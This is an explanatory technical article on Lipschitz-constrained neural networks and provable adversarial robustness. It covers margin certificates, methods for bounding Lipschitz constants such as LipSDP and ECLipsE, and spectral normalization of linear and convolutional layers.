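# Lipschitz-constrained deep networks and provable adversarial robustness: bounding layers and bounding residual blocks

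## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it prove that a prediction is robust?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who used the condition to work out when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Machine learning researchers adopted it because a change to the input that no person would notice often changes a neural network's prediction. If a network's Lipschitz constant is small and known, running the network once on an input can be enough to prove that no small change to that input alters the prediction.

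### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network is a chain of simple functions, called layers, whose numerical weights are adjusted during training. A classifier built from such a network has a score function F that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image written as one vector, and returns a score for each class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Many networks end with softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the predicted class and the analysis can leave it out. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class.

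An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. It used an optimization procedure to look for the smallest perturbation that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found an adversarial example for every sample tried on every network studied. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

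Random noise is far less harmful than perturbations chosen for a particular network. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable to people, and the network still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06, chosen for that network, brought its accuracy to zero. A test with random noise would have missed this problem, and any test that tries only a limited list of perturbations can miss it too, so a proof of robustness has to cover all perturbations at once.

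### The constant and the derivative

Written out, a score function F is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The smallest such L is Lip(F). Any larger number also satisfies the inequality, which is convenient: a proof of robustness can use an upper bound on the constant when nobody knows the constant itself. The condition applies to the scores and never to the final label. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out, the label jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary, and a function that jumps cannot be Lipschitz.

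For a linear layer F(x) = Wx + b, the offset b cancels when we subtract one output from another, so F(x) − F(x′) = W(x − x′). The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. This factor is called the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, and it equals the largest singular value of W. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3, even if inputs rarely differ in the first coordinate.

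Most functions are not linear, but a differentiable one is nearly linear close to any given point. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of its partial derivatives there, with one row per output and one column per input, and it describes how a tiny step away from x changes the outputs. The Lipschitz constant turns out to be the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere (strictly, the supremum, since F may only approach the value):

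Lip(F) = sup over x of ‖J(x)‖.

Lip(F) is at most the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ because of how F changes along the straight line from x to x′. The total change is the integral of J(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) as t runs from 0 to 1. At each point on the line, the Jacobian stretches x′ − x by at most a factor of the supremum, so the total change has length at most the supremum times ‖x′ − x‖. Lip(F) is also at least the supremum. A very short step from any point x in the direction that J(x) stretches most moves the output by almost exactly ‖J(x)‖ times the length of the step, so Lip(F) must be at least ‖J(x)‖ for every x.

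The first half needs the whole straight line to lie inside the domain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this condition explicitly when it gives the result for a function with a single output. In that case the Jacobian is one row, the gradient, and its spectral norm is its length. Networks with ReLU, a very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, have corners where no derivative exists. This matters little, because a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere and the supremum can be taken over the points where the derivative exists.

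A residual block computes x + g(x), where a skip connection carries the input x unchanged and g is the residual branch, usually a few layers. The block's Jacobian is I + J_g(x), where I is the identity matrix and J_g is the Jacobian of g. The block's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on how J_g combines with the identity as well as on the size of J_g.

### The margin certificate

Suppose that F is L-Lipschitz, that the classifier picks class i at the input x, and that the margin there is m > 0. Then the classifier still picks class i at x + δ for every perturbation δ with

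‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius. To prove this, let a = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the vector of changes in the scores. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖a‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. At x, class i leads any other class j by at least m, and the perturbation changes this lead by aᵢ − aⱼ. That difference is the inner product of a with a vector that has +1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2 ‖a‖ ≤ √2 L‖δ‖, which is less than m because ‖δ‖ is smaller than the certified radius. Class i therefore stays ahead of every other class, and the prediction does not change.

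The factor is √2 because L‖δ‖ limits the length of the whole vector of score changes. If each score could move by the full L‖δ‖, the factor would be 2. Within this limit, a perturbation closes the gap most by lowering the winning score and raising a rival's by the same amount, L‖δ‖/√2 each, which shrinks the gap by √2 L‖δ‖. The inequality is strict because the two scores could tie at exactly the certified radius. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) instead make the condition on the margin strict, requiring m > √2 Lε, so that the certificate includes perturbations of length exactly ε.

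The result took about five years to reach this form. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of a network can amplify a perturbation and observed that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the first guarantee for an individual input in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, using the gradients of score differences in a neighbourhood of the input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) then proved the version with √2 and a single constant for the whole network in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

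Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a tighter variant for networks that end in a linear layer. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be the rows of the last weight matrix W that produce the scores of classes i and j, and let K bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. The lead of i over j can then change by at most K ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ‖δ‖. Since ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is never more than √2 ‖W‖, this bound is at least as tight as the general formula with L = K‖W‖, and it is much tighter when the two rows are similar.

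### A worked example

An input whose two highest scores are 4.0 and 1.0 has a margin of 3.0. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is 3.0/√2, or about 2.12. If the best proven bound is L = 100, the same scores give a radius of about 0.021.

Papers on small colour images usually report results at a radius of 36/255, about 0.141, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of this size could change one pixel value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, a hundred values by 3.6 steps each, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by about 0.65 of a step each. The example passes with L = 1, which requires a margin of only 0.2, but fails with L = 100, which requires about 20. With a margin of 3.0, the largest bound that passes is about L = 15.

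Multiplying every score by ten does not change the certified radius, because it multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten. A large margin alone therefore does not show that a prediction is robust. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. On an ordinary 56-layer residual network, one image has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On a 1-Lipschitz network, the same image has a certified radius of about 0.24. Since a margin can fall by at most √2 L per unit of distance, these figures also imply that the ordinary network has a true Lipschitz constant of roughly 100 or more. Even an exact calculation of that constant could not certify a radius above about 0.07 for this image.

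### How far the certificate falls short

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and it can be much smaller than that distance. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small Lipschitz bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. The radius may be small because the network is steep near the input, because it is steep somewhere else, or because the proved bound is far above the true Lipschitz constant.

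Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to measure these effects separately. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, they compared the certified radius with the smallest perturbation found by the DeepFool attack, and split the gap into three factors. Their computed bound was 39.9 times their estimate of the network's true constant. Using a local constant, which holds only near the input, would have gained a further factor of 1.13. The remaining factor, between the local certificate and the attack, was 1.82. They estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find, a method that can underestimate them but not overestimate them. The 39.9 may therefore be somewhat too high, but it is still by far the largest factor. When they trained the network to have large margins relative to its bound, the factors shrank to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius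 rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

Hein and Andriushchenko had argued for local constants because, in their view, an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them. The sharp transitions determine the global constant, which therefore gives weak certificates everywhere else. They instead choose a ball of some radius R around the input, bound the gradient of each score difference inside it, and divide the lead by that bound. The certified radius cannot exceed R, because the bound doesn't cover gradients outside the ball. The guarantee is exact for linear classifiers. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global bounds of the kind that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. But they could evaluate the local bounds only for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for networks with one hidden layer,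 because the computation required grows rapidly with depth.

The argument from sharp transitions has a good reply, at least for two classes, because the same decision boundary can come from many score functions, some much gentler than others. Let the score be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz and gives the same decisions as the steep one. It also makes the certificate exact, because its absolute value is the distance to the nearest change of label. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers that aim for this property. So a limit of L = 1 excludes no two-class boundary. Whether training can find the gentle score function is a practical question. The factor of 1.13 in Tsuzuku's experiment suggests that locality itself may help less than Hein and Andriushchenko's factor of eight would suggest, though the two experiments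 used different networks and compared different quantities.

### What the certificate covers

Researchers compare models by certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate at a stated radius. With a Lipschitz bound L, an input counts towards CRA at radius ε when the score of its true class exceeds every other score by more than √2 Lε. The true robust accuracy is at least the CRA, since some predictions are stable but have no certificate, and at most the accuracy under attack, since an attack may miss adversarial examples.

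A classifier is robust at x with radius ε if it assigns the same label to every input within ε of x. It is certifiable if some computation returns a radius for which this holds. Brau and colleagues give an example of each property without the other. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool, with no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its boundary has a simple formula, but if its margins are small, the certified radii will be small too.

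A stable prediction can still be wrong. If the network classifies a cat as a dog with a large margin, the certificate proves that it will also classify slightly altered versions of the picture as a dog. A network with constant scores that always favour "dog" never changes its answer, but it is useless. CRA therefore counts only correct predictions, which requires a labelled test set. For a new image, the certificate alone does not show that the prediction is correct.

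The certificate also covers only perturbations that are small in the norm used to bound L. Shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels barely changes it for a human viewer, but can alter many pixel values and so lie far outside a small Euclidean ball. Another common threat model lets an attacker change each of the d input values by up to t (the ℓ∞ norm). Such a perturbation can have Euclidean length t√d, so a Euclidean radius r protects only up to t = r/√d. Tsuzuku and colleagues convert their median radius of 1.02 to 0.036 per pixel this way, and they concede that a method built for the ℓ∞ norm had certified 0.1 per pixel on more than 94% of examples with the same network design. One can also certify robustness directly in another ℓₚ norm if L is bounded in that norm. Brau and colleagues then replace √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, which gives 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ₁.

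### Other routes to robustness

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, does not prove that a network is robust. During training, an attack searches for damaging perturbations of each example, and the network learns from the altered examples as well. This often makes networks much harder to fool. But the search is approximate, so it can show only that particular attacks failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that relied on such evidence.

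Complete verification encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints, and a solver either proves that the label cannot change or finds a counterexample. It can therefore certify every robust prediction, whereas a Lipschitz certificate may miss some. However, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known algorithm can take impractically long as the network grows. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). Incomplete verifiers solve an easier, relaxed problem, but sometimes cannot determine whether a prediction is robust.

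Randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead. It takes any base classifier, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, and returns the class that comes up most often. If the most likely class has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up p₂, the prediction cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cohen and colleagues proved this formula, and proved that no larger radius is possible for someone who knows only the two probabilities. It is closely related to the margin certificate. The quantities Φ⁻¹(p₁) and Φ⁻¹(p₂) behave like scores, each of them (1/σ)-Lipschitz, and the formula is their margin divided by 2/σ. The factor is 2 here, and not √2, because the Lipschitz bound applies to each score separately.

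Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so smoothing estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds with a 50-layer residual network. A Lipschitz certificate takes a single pass through the network and has no sampling error.

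Smoothing had the advantage of scale. It works with a base network of any size and design, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence that had been made to work on ImageNet, where it certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues considered bounds from global Lipschitz constants very loose for expressive networks, but that judgement now looks dated. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, and improves on the CRA of earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at a radius of 1. These networks satisfy the bound by design. An ordinary trained network also has a Lipschitz constant, but its value is not known from training, and the quick estimate, which multiplies the constants of the layers, is usually far too large to certify anything.

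## Why is a network's Lipschitz constant hard to compute?

The quick estimate follows from a rule about applying one function after another. If f stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most Lip(f), and g then stretches the result by at most Lip(g), the two together stretch it by at most the product:

Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) Lip(f).

A plain feed-forward network alternates linear layers, with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K, and activation functions such as ReLU, which act on each number separately. ReLU never increases a distance, so its factor is 1, and applying the rule at every layer leaves only the spectral norms:

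Lip(F) ≤ ‖W_K‖ ⋯ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

This is the layer product bound, which is always valid and needs only one spectral norm per layer. Other activations contribute their own factors, which are easy to get wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work listed the constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, as 1 when the true value is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but each sigmoid layer then multiplies the bound by an unnecessary factor of 4.

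### When the worst directions do not line up

Suppose a network applies W₁ = diag(2, 0.5), then a ReLU, then W₂ = diag(0.5, 2). Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms bounds the Lipschitz constant by 4. But W₂ reverses W₁'s scaling of each coordinate, so the output is (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)) and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Composing ten copies of this network still gives a constant of 1, while the bound grows to 4¹⁰, just over a million.

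The product bound is loose because W₁ stretches the first coordinate most and W₂ stretches the second, so no perturbation is stretched by the maximum amount at both layers, as the bound assumes. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) shows that, in general, the product is exact only if each activation layer turns the direction of one matrix's largest output into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. An activation can only rescale each coordinate separately, so it can do little to align the two directions.

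They also calculated how much misalignment can matter. If each matrix has one dominant singular value and the directions are random, each activation layer in a wide network lowers the bound by a factor of about π. With five linear layers, the product would be about 100 times too large. Trained matrices don't fit these assumptions well, so they measured the effect in ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer and only two inputs, few enough for a grid search over the input space to come close to the true constant.

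| Layers | Layer product bound | Grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The bound grew almost 600-fold as the depth increased from four layers to ten, while the constant less than tripled. For AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million, and nobody knows how far that is from the true constant.

Some of this looseness comes only from the choice of weights used to represent the function. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so dividing the weights going into a neuron by some λ > 0 and multiplying the weights coming out of it by λ leaves the network's function unchanged. In the diagonal example, using λ = 2 for the first neuron and λ = 0.5 for the second turns both matrices into the identity, and the product falls to 1. Rescaling can also increase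 the bound. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, note that any ReLU network has an equivalent version whose layer product bound is arbitrarily large.

### Exact computation is NP-hard

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian at an input is W₂ diag(σ) W₁, where σᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active at that input and 0 otherwise. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all the on-off patterns σ that some input produces. A hundred neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

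Scaman and Virmaux proved that even for this small kind of network, deciding whether the Lipschitz constant is below a given number is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. In their proof, they choose the two matrices so that the squared norm is a convex quadratic function of σ and every pattern occurs for some input. Maximizing such a function over a hypercube was already known to be NP-hard.

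The hardness result concerns the worst case, and exact methods exist. Kuang and colleagues list several, based on mixed-integer programming or on splitting the input space into ever smaller pieces, all of which take exponential time. For larger networks, the practical aim is to prove an upper bound that is tighter than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and still feasible to compute.

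### LipSDP

The best-known method of this kind is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It applies to activations whose slope lies between 0 and 1, including ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

Consider a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs to the hidden neurons then differ by Δu = W₁Δx, their outputs differ by some Δz, and the network's outputs differ by W₂Δz. For neuron i, the slope condition means that Δzᵢ = sΔuᵢ for some s between 0 and 1. It follows that

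Δzᵢ (Δuᵢ − Δzᵢ) = s(1 − s) Δuᵢ² ≥ 0.

This quadratic constraint requires a neuron's output to move in the same direction as its input, and no further than the input does. The layer product bound uses only the limit on distance.

Now give each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, and suppose that some number ρ satisfies

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² ≥ 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δzᵢ (Δuᵢ − Δzᵢ)

for all vectors Δx and Δz. The right-hand side is never negative when Δz comes from the actual network. The left-hand side is then not negative either, so ‖W₂Δz‖ ≤ √ρ ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is a proved Lipschitz bound.

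After substituting W₁Δx for Δu, both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δz. The inequality therefore holds for all vectors exactly when the following matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights λᵢ, and a semicolon separates the two rows of blocks:

M = [ ρI, −W₁ᵀΛ ; −ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂ ].

The unknowns ρ and Λ appear linearly in M, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Finding the smallest ρ that satisfies an LMI is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find. In the diagonal example, λ₁ = 0.25 and λ₂ = 4 allow ρ = 1, the exact value.

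For a deeper network, LipSDP combines one set of quadratic constraints per hidden layer into a single large matrix. Because it treats the layers together, its bound can account for misalignment between the directions that each layer stretches most.

The bound is still not exact, partly because the biases (the offsets added in each layer) cancel out of Δu, so the bound doesn't depend on them. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) is a network with two hidden neurons. Its layer product bound is 2. LipSDP gives 1, which is correct for any nonzero b. At b = 0 the neurons cancel and the true constant is 0, but LipSDP still gives 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that this kind of error can reach a factor proportional to d for a layer of d neurons, and that the errors can multiply with depth.

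### What a tighter bound costs

The version above uses one weight per neuron and is called LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, which is faster but gives looser bounds. Its best bound in the diagonal example is 2.125. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with constraints that link pairs of neurons, but Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) report in *ECLipsE* that a later counterexample showed it to be invalid, leaving only the neuron and layer versions.

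Computation time grows quickly with network size. LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and over 12 minutes on one with 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times the neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 500 layers of 100 neurons by splitting the network into five-layer pieces, but multiplying the pieces' bounds brings back some of the looseness.

Later researchers have mostly tried to break up the large matrix without losing accuracy. Each layer receives input only from the layer before, so most blocks of the matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. ECLipsE works through the network in order, solving a problem the size of one layer at each step and passing on a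 matrix that summarizes the earlier layers. The split is exact, but the method fixes each layer's weights λᵢ before it reaches most of the later layers, so it can miss the best combination. Xu and Sivaranjani still found its bounds very close to those of LipSDP-Neuron.

For n hidden layers of m neurons, they estimate that the computation is of order n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP and nm⁴ for ECLipsE. Doubling the depth thus multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP and by 2 for ECLipsE. On random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. A simplified version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the optimization at each step with a formula, which reduces the computation to order nm³. It handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in under 16 seconds, whereas ECLipsE exceeded its half-hour limit at a width of 300. The formula gives a somewhat less accurate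 bound, which is 2.87 for the diagonal example.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, avoid semidefinite programming altogether. They write the activation as φ(u) = u/2 + ψ(u), where the slope of ψ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. For one hidden layer this gives the bound

½ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖,

which can never exceed the layer product, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖. In the diagonal example W₂W₁ is the identity, and the bound is 2.5.

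*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews newer variants that are often tighter than ECLipsE-Fast. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. This helps only if the optimizer reaches that optimum. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff, which is based on eigenvalue optimization, it returned bounds 10 to 100 times larger than the layer product for networks of moderate size. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that methods derived from LipSDP still scale much worse than multiplying norms.

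Extra computation tightens the bound much more on some networks than on others. Kuang and colleagues estimate that the layer product was too high by a factor of more than 10²⁰ in one of the 2019 LipSDP experiments, on a 100-layer network with random weights. On a trained three-layer network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the layer product was 26.78. ECLipsE lowered the bound to 17.88 in just under five minutes, which would increase certified radii by about half. Searching only for the best rescaling of the neurons lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time.

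It is hard to tell how close even the best bounds are to the true Lipschitz constant. On trained MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP's bound came close to ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which Fazlyab and colleagues treated as a lower bound on the true constant. But this norm can exceed the true constant. Kuang and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)), which is zero for every x and so has a Lipschitz constant of zero, although the product of its weights has norm one million.

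Size remains a problem too. Image networks usually use convolutional layers, and the ECLipsE methods treat each one as an ordinary matrix. With 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, that matrix has 65,536 rows, compared with 1,000 in the widest network Xu and Sivaranjani tested. In 2024, they left residual networks to future work.

### Local bounds and sampled estimates

All the bounds so far are global, meaning they hold for every pair of inputs, including images unlike any real photograph. A local constant, which covers only a chosen region, can be much lower.

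In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) adapt the LMI to a ball around a given input. They first bound how far each neuron's input can move within the ball, which narrows the range of slopes its activation can have there. Tanh, for instance, is almost flat when its input is far from zero. They prove that narrower slope ranges never make the optimal LMI bound worse. In their experiments, as the ball shrank, the bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre, which is a lower limit on any valid local bound.

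A local Lipschitz bound has to be recalculated for every input. Fazlyab and colleagues (2023) question whether this is worthwhile, since other local verification methods may be more accurate with a similar amount of computation.

A robustness certificate requires a proved upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the bound is too high, the certificate is still valid, but the certified radius is smaller than it could be. An estimate taken from the steepest gradient among sampled inputs can fall below the true constant, and the certificate may then be false.

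For the ten-layer network in the table, the steepest gradient found was 10.0 on the dataset, 5.8 with simulated annealing (a randomized search for the maximum), and 17.1 with grid search. A certificate based on 5.8 would have given radii about three times too large, even though the problem has only two inputs.

SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's improved method, has a similar weakness. It finds the worst on-off pattern for each pair of neighbouring layers separately, which lowered the AlexNet figure from 36 million to about 5.5 million. For wide layers, however, it searches by gradient ascent and may miss the worst pattern, so Xu and Sivaranjani left it out of their comparison of upper bounds.

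### From measuring to building

An ordinary network's true Lipschitz constant can be too large for useful certificates, as with the 56-layer residual network described earlier, so even measuring it exactly would not be enough. Training has to lower the constant, which means computing the bound at every weight update, perhaps many thousands of times, and also computing how each weight affects it. A semidefinite program that takes minutes per network is too slow for this.

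The layer product is fast enough to compute, and its looseness is less of a problem because training against a bound can remove much of the gap between the bound and the true constant, as it did for Tsuzuku and colleagues. Kuang and colleagues support this with newer methods, combining the layer product with an activation that replaces each number with its cosine and sine and whose Jacobian has only singular values of 1. At most of the Lipschitz limits they tested, their classifiers reached a lower training objective (cross-entropy) than several designs based on more elaborate bounds. This objective measures how well a network fits under a Lipschitz limit, which is related to certified accuracy but distinct from it.

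Most researchers who want certificates now use layers that are 1-Lipschitz whatever their weights, including some designs derived by solving an LMI in advance. A chain of such layers has a layer product bound of at most 1 throughout training, so nobody has to measure the finished network's constant. Misaligned directions can still make the true constant smaller than 1. The certificates remain valid, but the network is flatter than the limit requires, which can reduce its accuracy.

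## How is each linear layer constrained?

A linear layer x ↦ Wx + b is 1-Lipschitz exactly when no singular value of W exceeds 1. Ordinary gradient descent does nothing to keep W within this limit, so the training method or the design of the layer has to enforce it. One early method, spectral normalization, divides W by its largest singular value. Many others also bring the remaining singular values up to 1, or close to it. A small matrix is enough to compare them:

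W = [ 1, 1 ; 0, 1 ],

which has singular values of 1.618 and 0.618.

### Spectral normalization

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) adds a penalty on the squared spectral norm of every weight matrix to the training objective. The goal was better accuracy on new data, and the penalty helped most with very large training batches. With batches of 4,096 images, it raised a network's test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 63.9% to 69.7%. But the penalty only pushes the norms down and doesn't hold them at a chosen value, so nobody knows before training what Lipschitz bound the finished network will satisfy.

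Instead of using a penalty, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divided the weight matrix W by its spectral norm. The layer applies W/‖W‖, while gradient descent updates the unconstrained W. They used this spectral normalization to stabilize the training of image generators, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones.

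Both papers estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration. It starts from a random unit vector v and repeats

v ← WᵀWv / ‖WᵀWv‖,

with ‖Wv‖ as the current estimate. To see why this works, write v as a sum of components along the directions that W stretches by σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. Multiplying by WᵀW scales each component by its σ², so the first one gradually takes over. Relative to it, the second shrinks by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)² in each round, which is slow when the two values are close. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, because no unit vector is stretched by more than ‖W‖. For the example matrix, starting from v = (1, 0), the estimates are 1, 1.581, 1.6172 and 1.61802.

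One round of power iteration after each weight update is usually enough, which avoids the extra computation of running several. A single update changes W only slightly, so the direction that W stretches most also moves only slightly. Power iteration can therefore start from the previous update's v, and each round refines the earlier estimate. Miyato and colleagues found that in a discriminator with seven convolutional layers, the normalized spectral norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, although two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. Errors of this size did not visibly harm image generation, but they matter for a robustness certificate because dividing W by an estimate that is too low leaves its norm above 1.

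Division also shrinks every other singular value by the same factor. The example matrix ends up with singular values of 1 and 0.382, and a matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 would end up with 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Signals in the weaker directions fade as they pass through several such layers, as do gradients passing back through them.

Miyato and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving the ratios between singular values alone, because training can then determine how many features each layer keeps. They compared their method with a penalty that pushes all singular values towards 1, and found that the penalty did worse as they widened the discriminator's last layers. They attributed this to the final layer working best with a fairly small set of features. A certified classifier, however, has to produce large margins while staying 1-Lipschitz, and a direction that shrinks at every layer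 can contribute little to the margin.

### Why convolutions are harder

A convolutional layer applies the same small array of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. With c input channels, c output channels and a k × k window, the kernel has k²c² weights. The layer is still linear, so some matrix M describes it, and ‖M‖ is the spectral norm that matters. On an n × n image, however, M has n²c rows and n²c columns.

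Both papers above rearranged the kernel into a matrix K with c rows and k²c columns, and normalized K instead of M. K turns one patch of the image into one output pixel, so its norm does not account for the overlap between patches. For example, suppose a 3 × 3 kernel with one channel has nine weights of 1/3. Then K is a single row with norm 1, so spectral normalization does not change it. But on an image with the same value everywhere, each output away from the edges is three times the input, so the layer can triple the norm of its input.

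With stride 1, where the window moves one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to at most k² patches. The squared lengths of all the patches therefore add up to at most k²‖x‖², so ‖M‖ ≤ k‖K‖. The norm of M is also at least ‖K‖, because the transpose of M maps a single output pixel to a single patch and stretches it by up to ‖K‖. So the shortcut never overestimates the norm, but it can underestimate it by a factor of up to k.

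Stride changes this factor. If the window moves k pixels at a time, the patches don't overlap and ‖K‖ is exact. Miyato and colleagues noted in a footnote that stride and padding affect the norm only up to a fixed constant. That may be harmless for training a discriminator, but the constants multiply across layers. Their network had four 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1, each with a factor of up to 3, and three 4 × 4 convolutions with stride 2, each with a factor of up to 2. Normalizing every K perfectly would therefore prove only that the seven layers together have a Lipschitz constant of at most 3⁴ × 2³ = 648.

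Padding determines what happens when the window hangs over the edge of the image. Circular padding wraps around to the opposite edge. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) shows how to compute all the singular values exactly for circular padding and stride 1. The method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A circular convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the c channel values by a c × c matrix whose entries come from the Fourier transform of the kernel. The singular values of M are the singular values of all n² of these matrices, and ‖M‖ is the largest of them. For the kernel whose nine weights are all 1/3, the matrix at frequency zero is the single number 3, the sum of the weights.

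For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels (n = 32, c = 64), this means 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 instead of one with 65,536 rows. The number of operations falls from order n⁶c³ to order n²c²(c + log n), and the code takes two lines of Python using NumPy.

Knowing all the singular values also lets Sedghi and colleagues clip only those above a limit, whereas spectral normalization scales them all. Clipping every 100 training steps cut the test error of a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%. However, the clipped convolution generally has a kernel as large as the whole image. To get back to k × k, they set the extra weights to zero, which can push the norm above the limit again. Repeating the two steps would converge to a k × k kernel within the limit, but they found this not worth the time during training.

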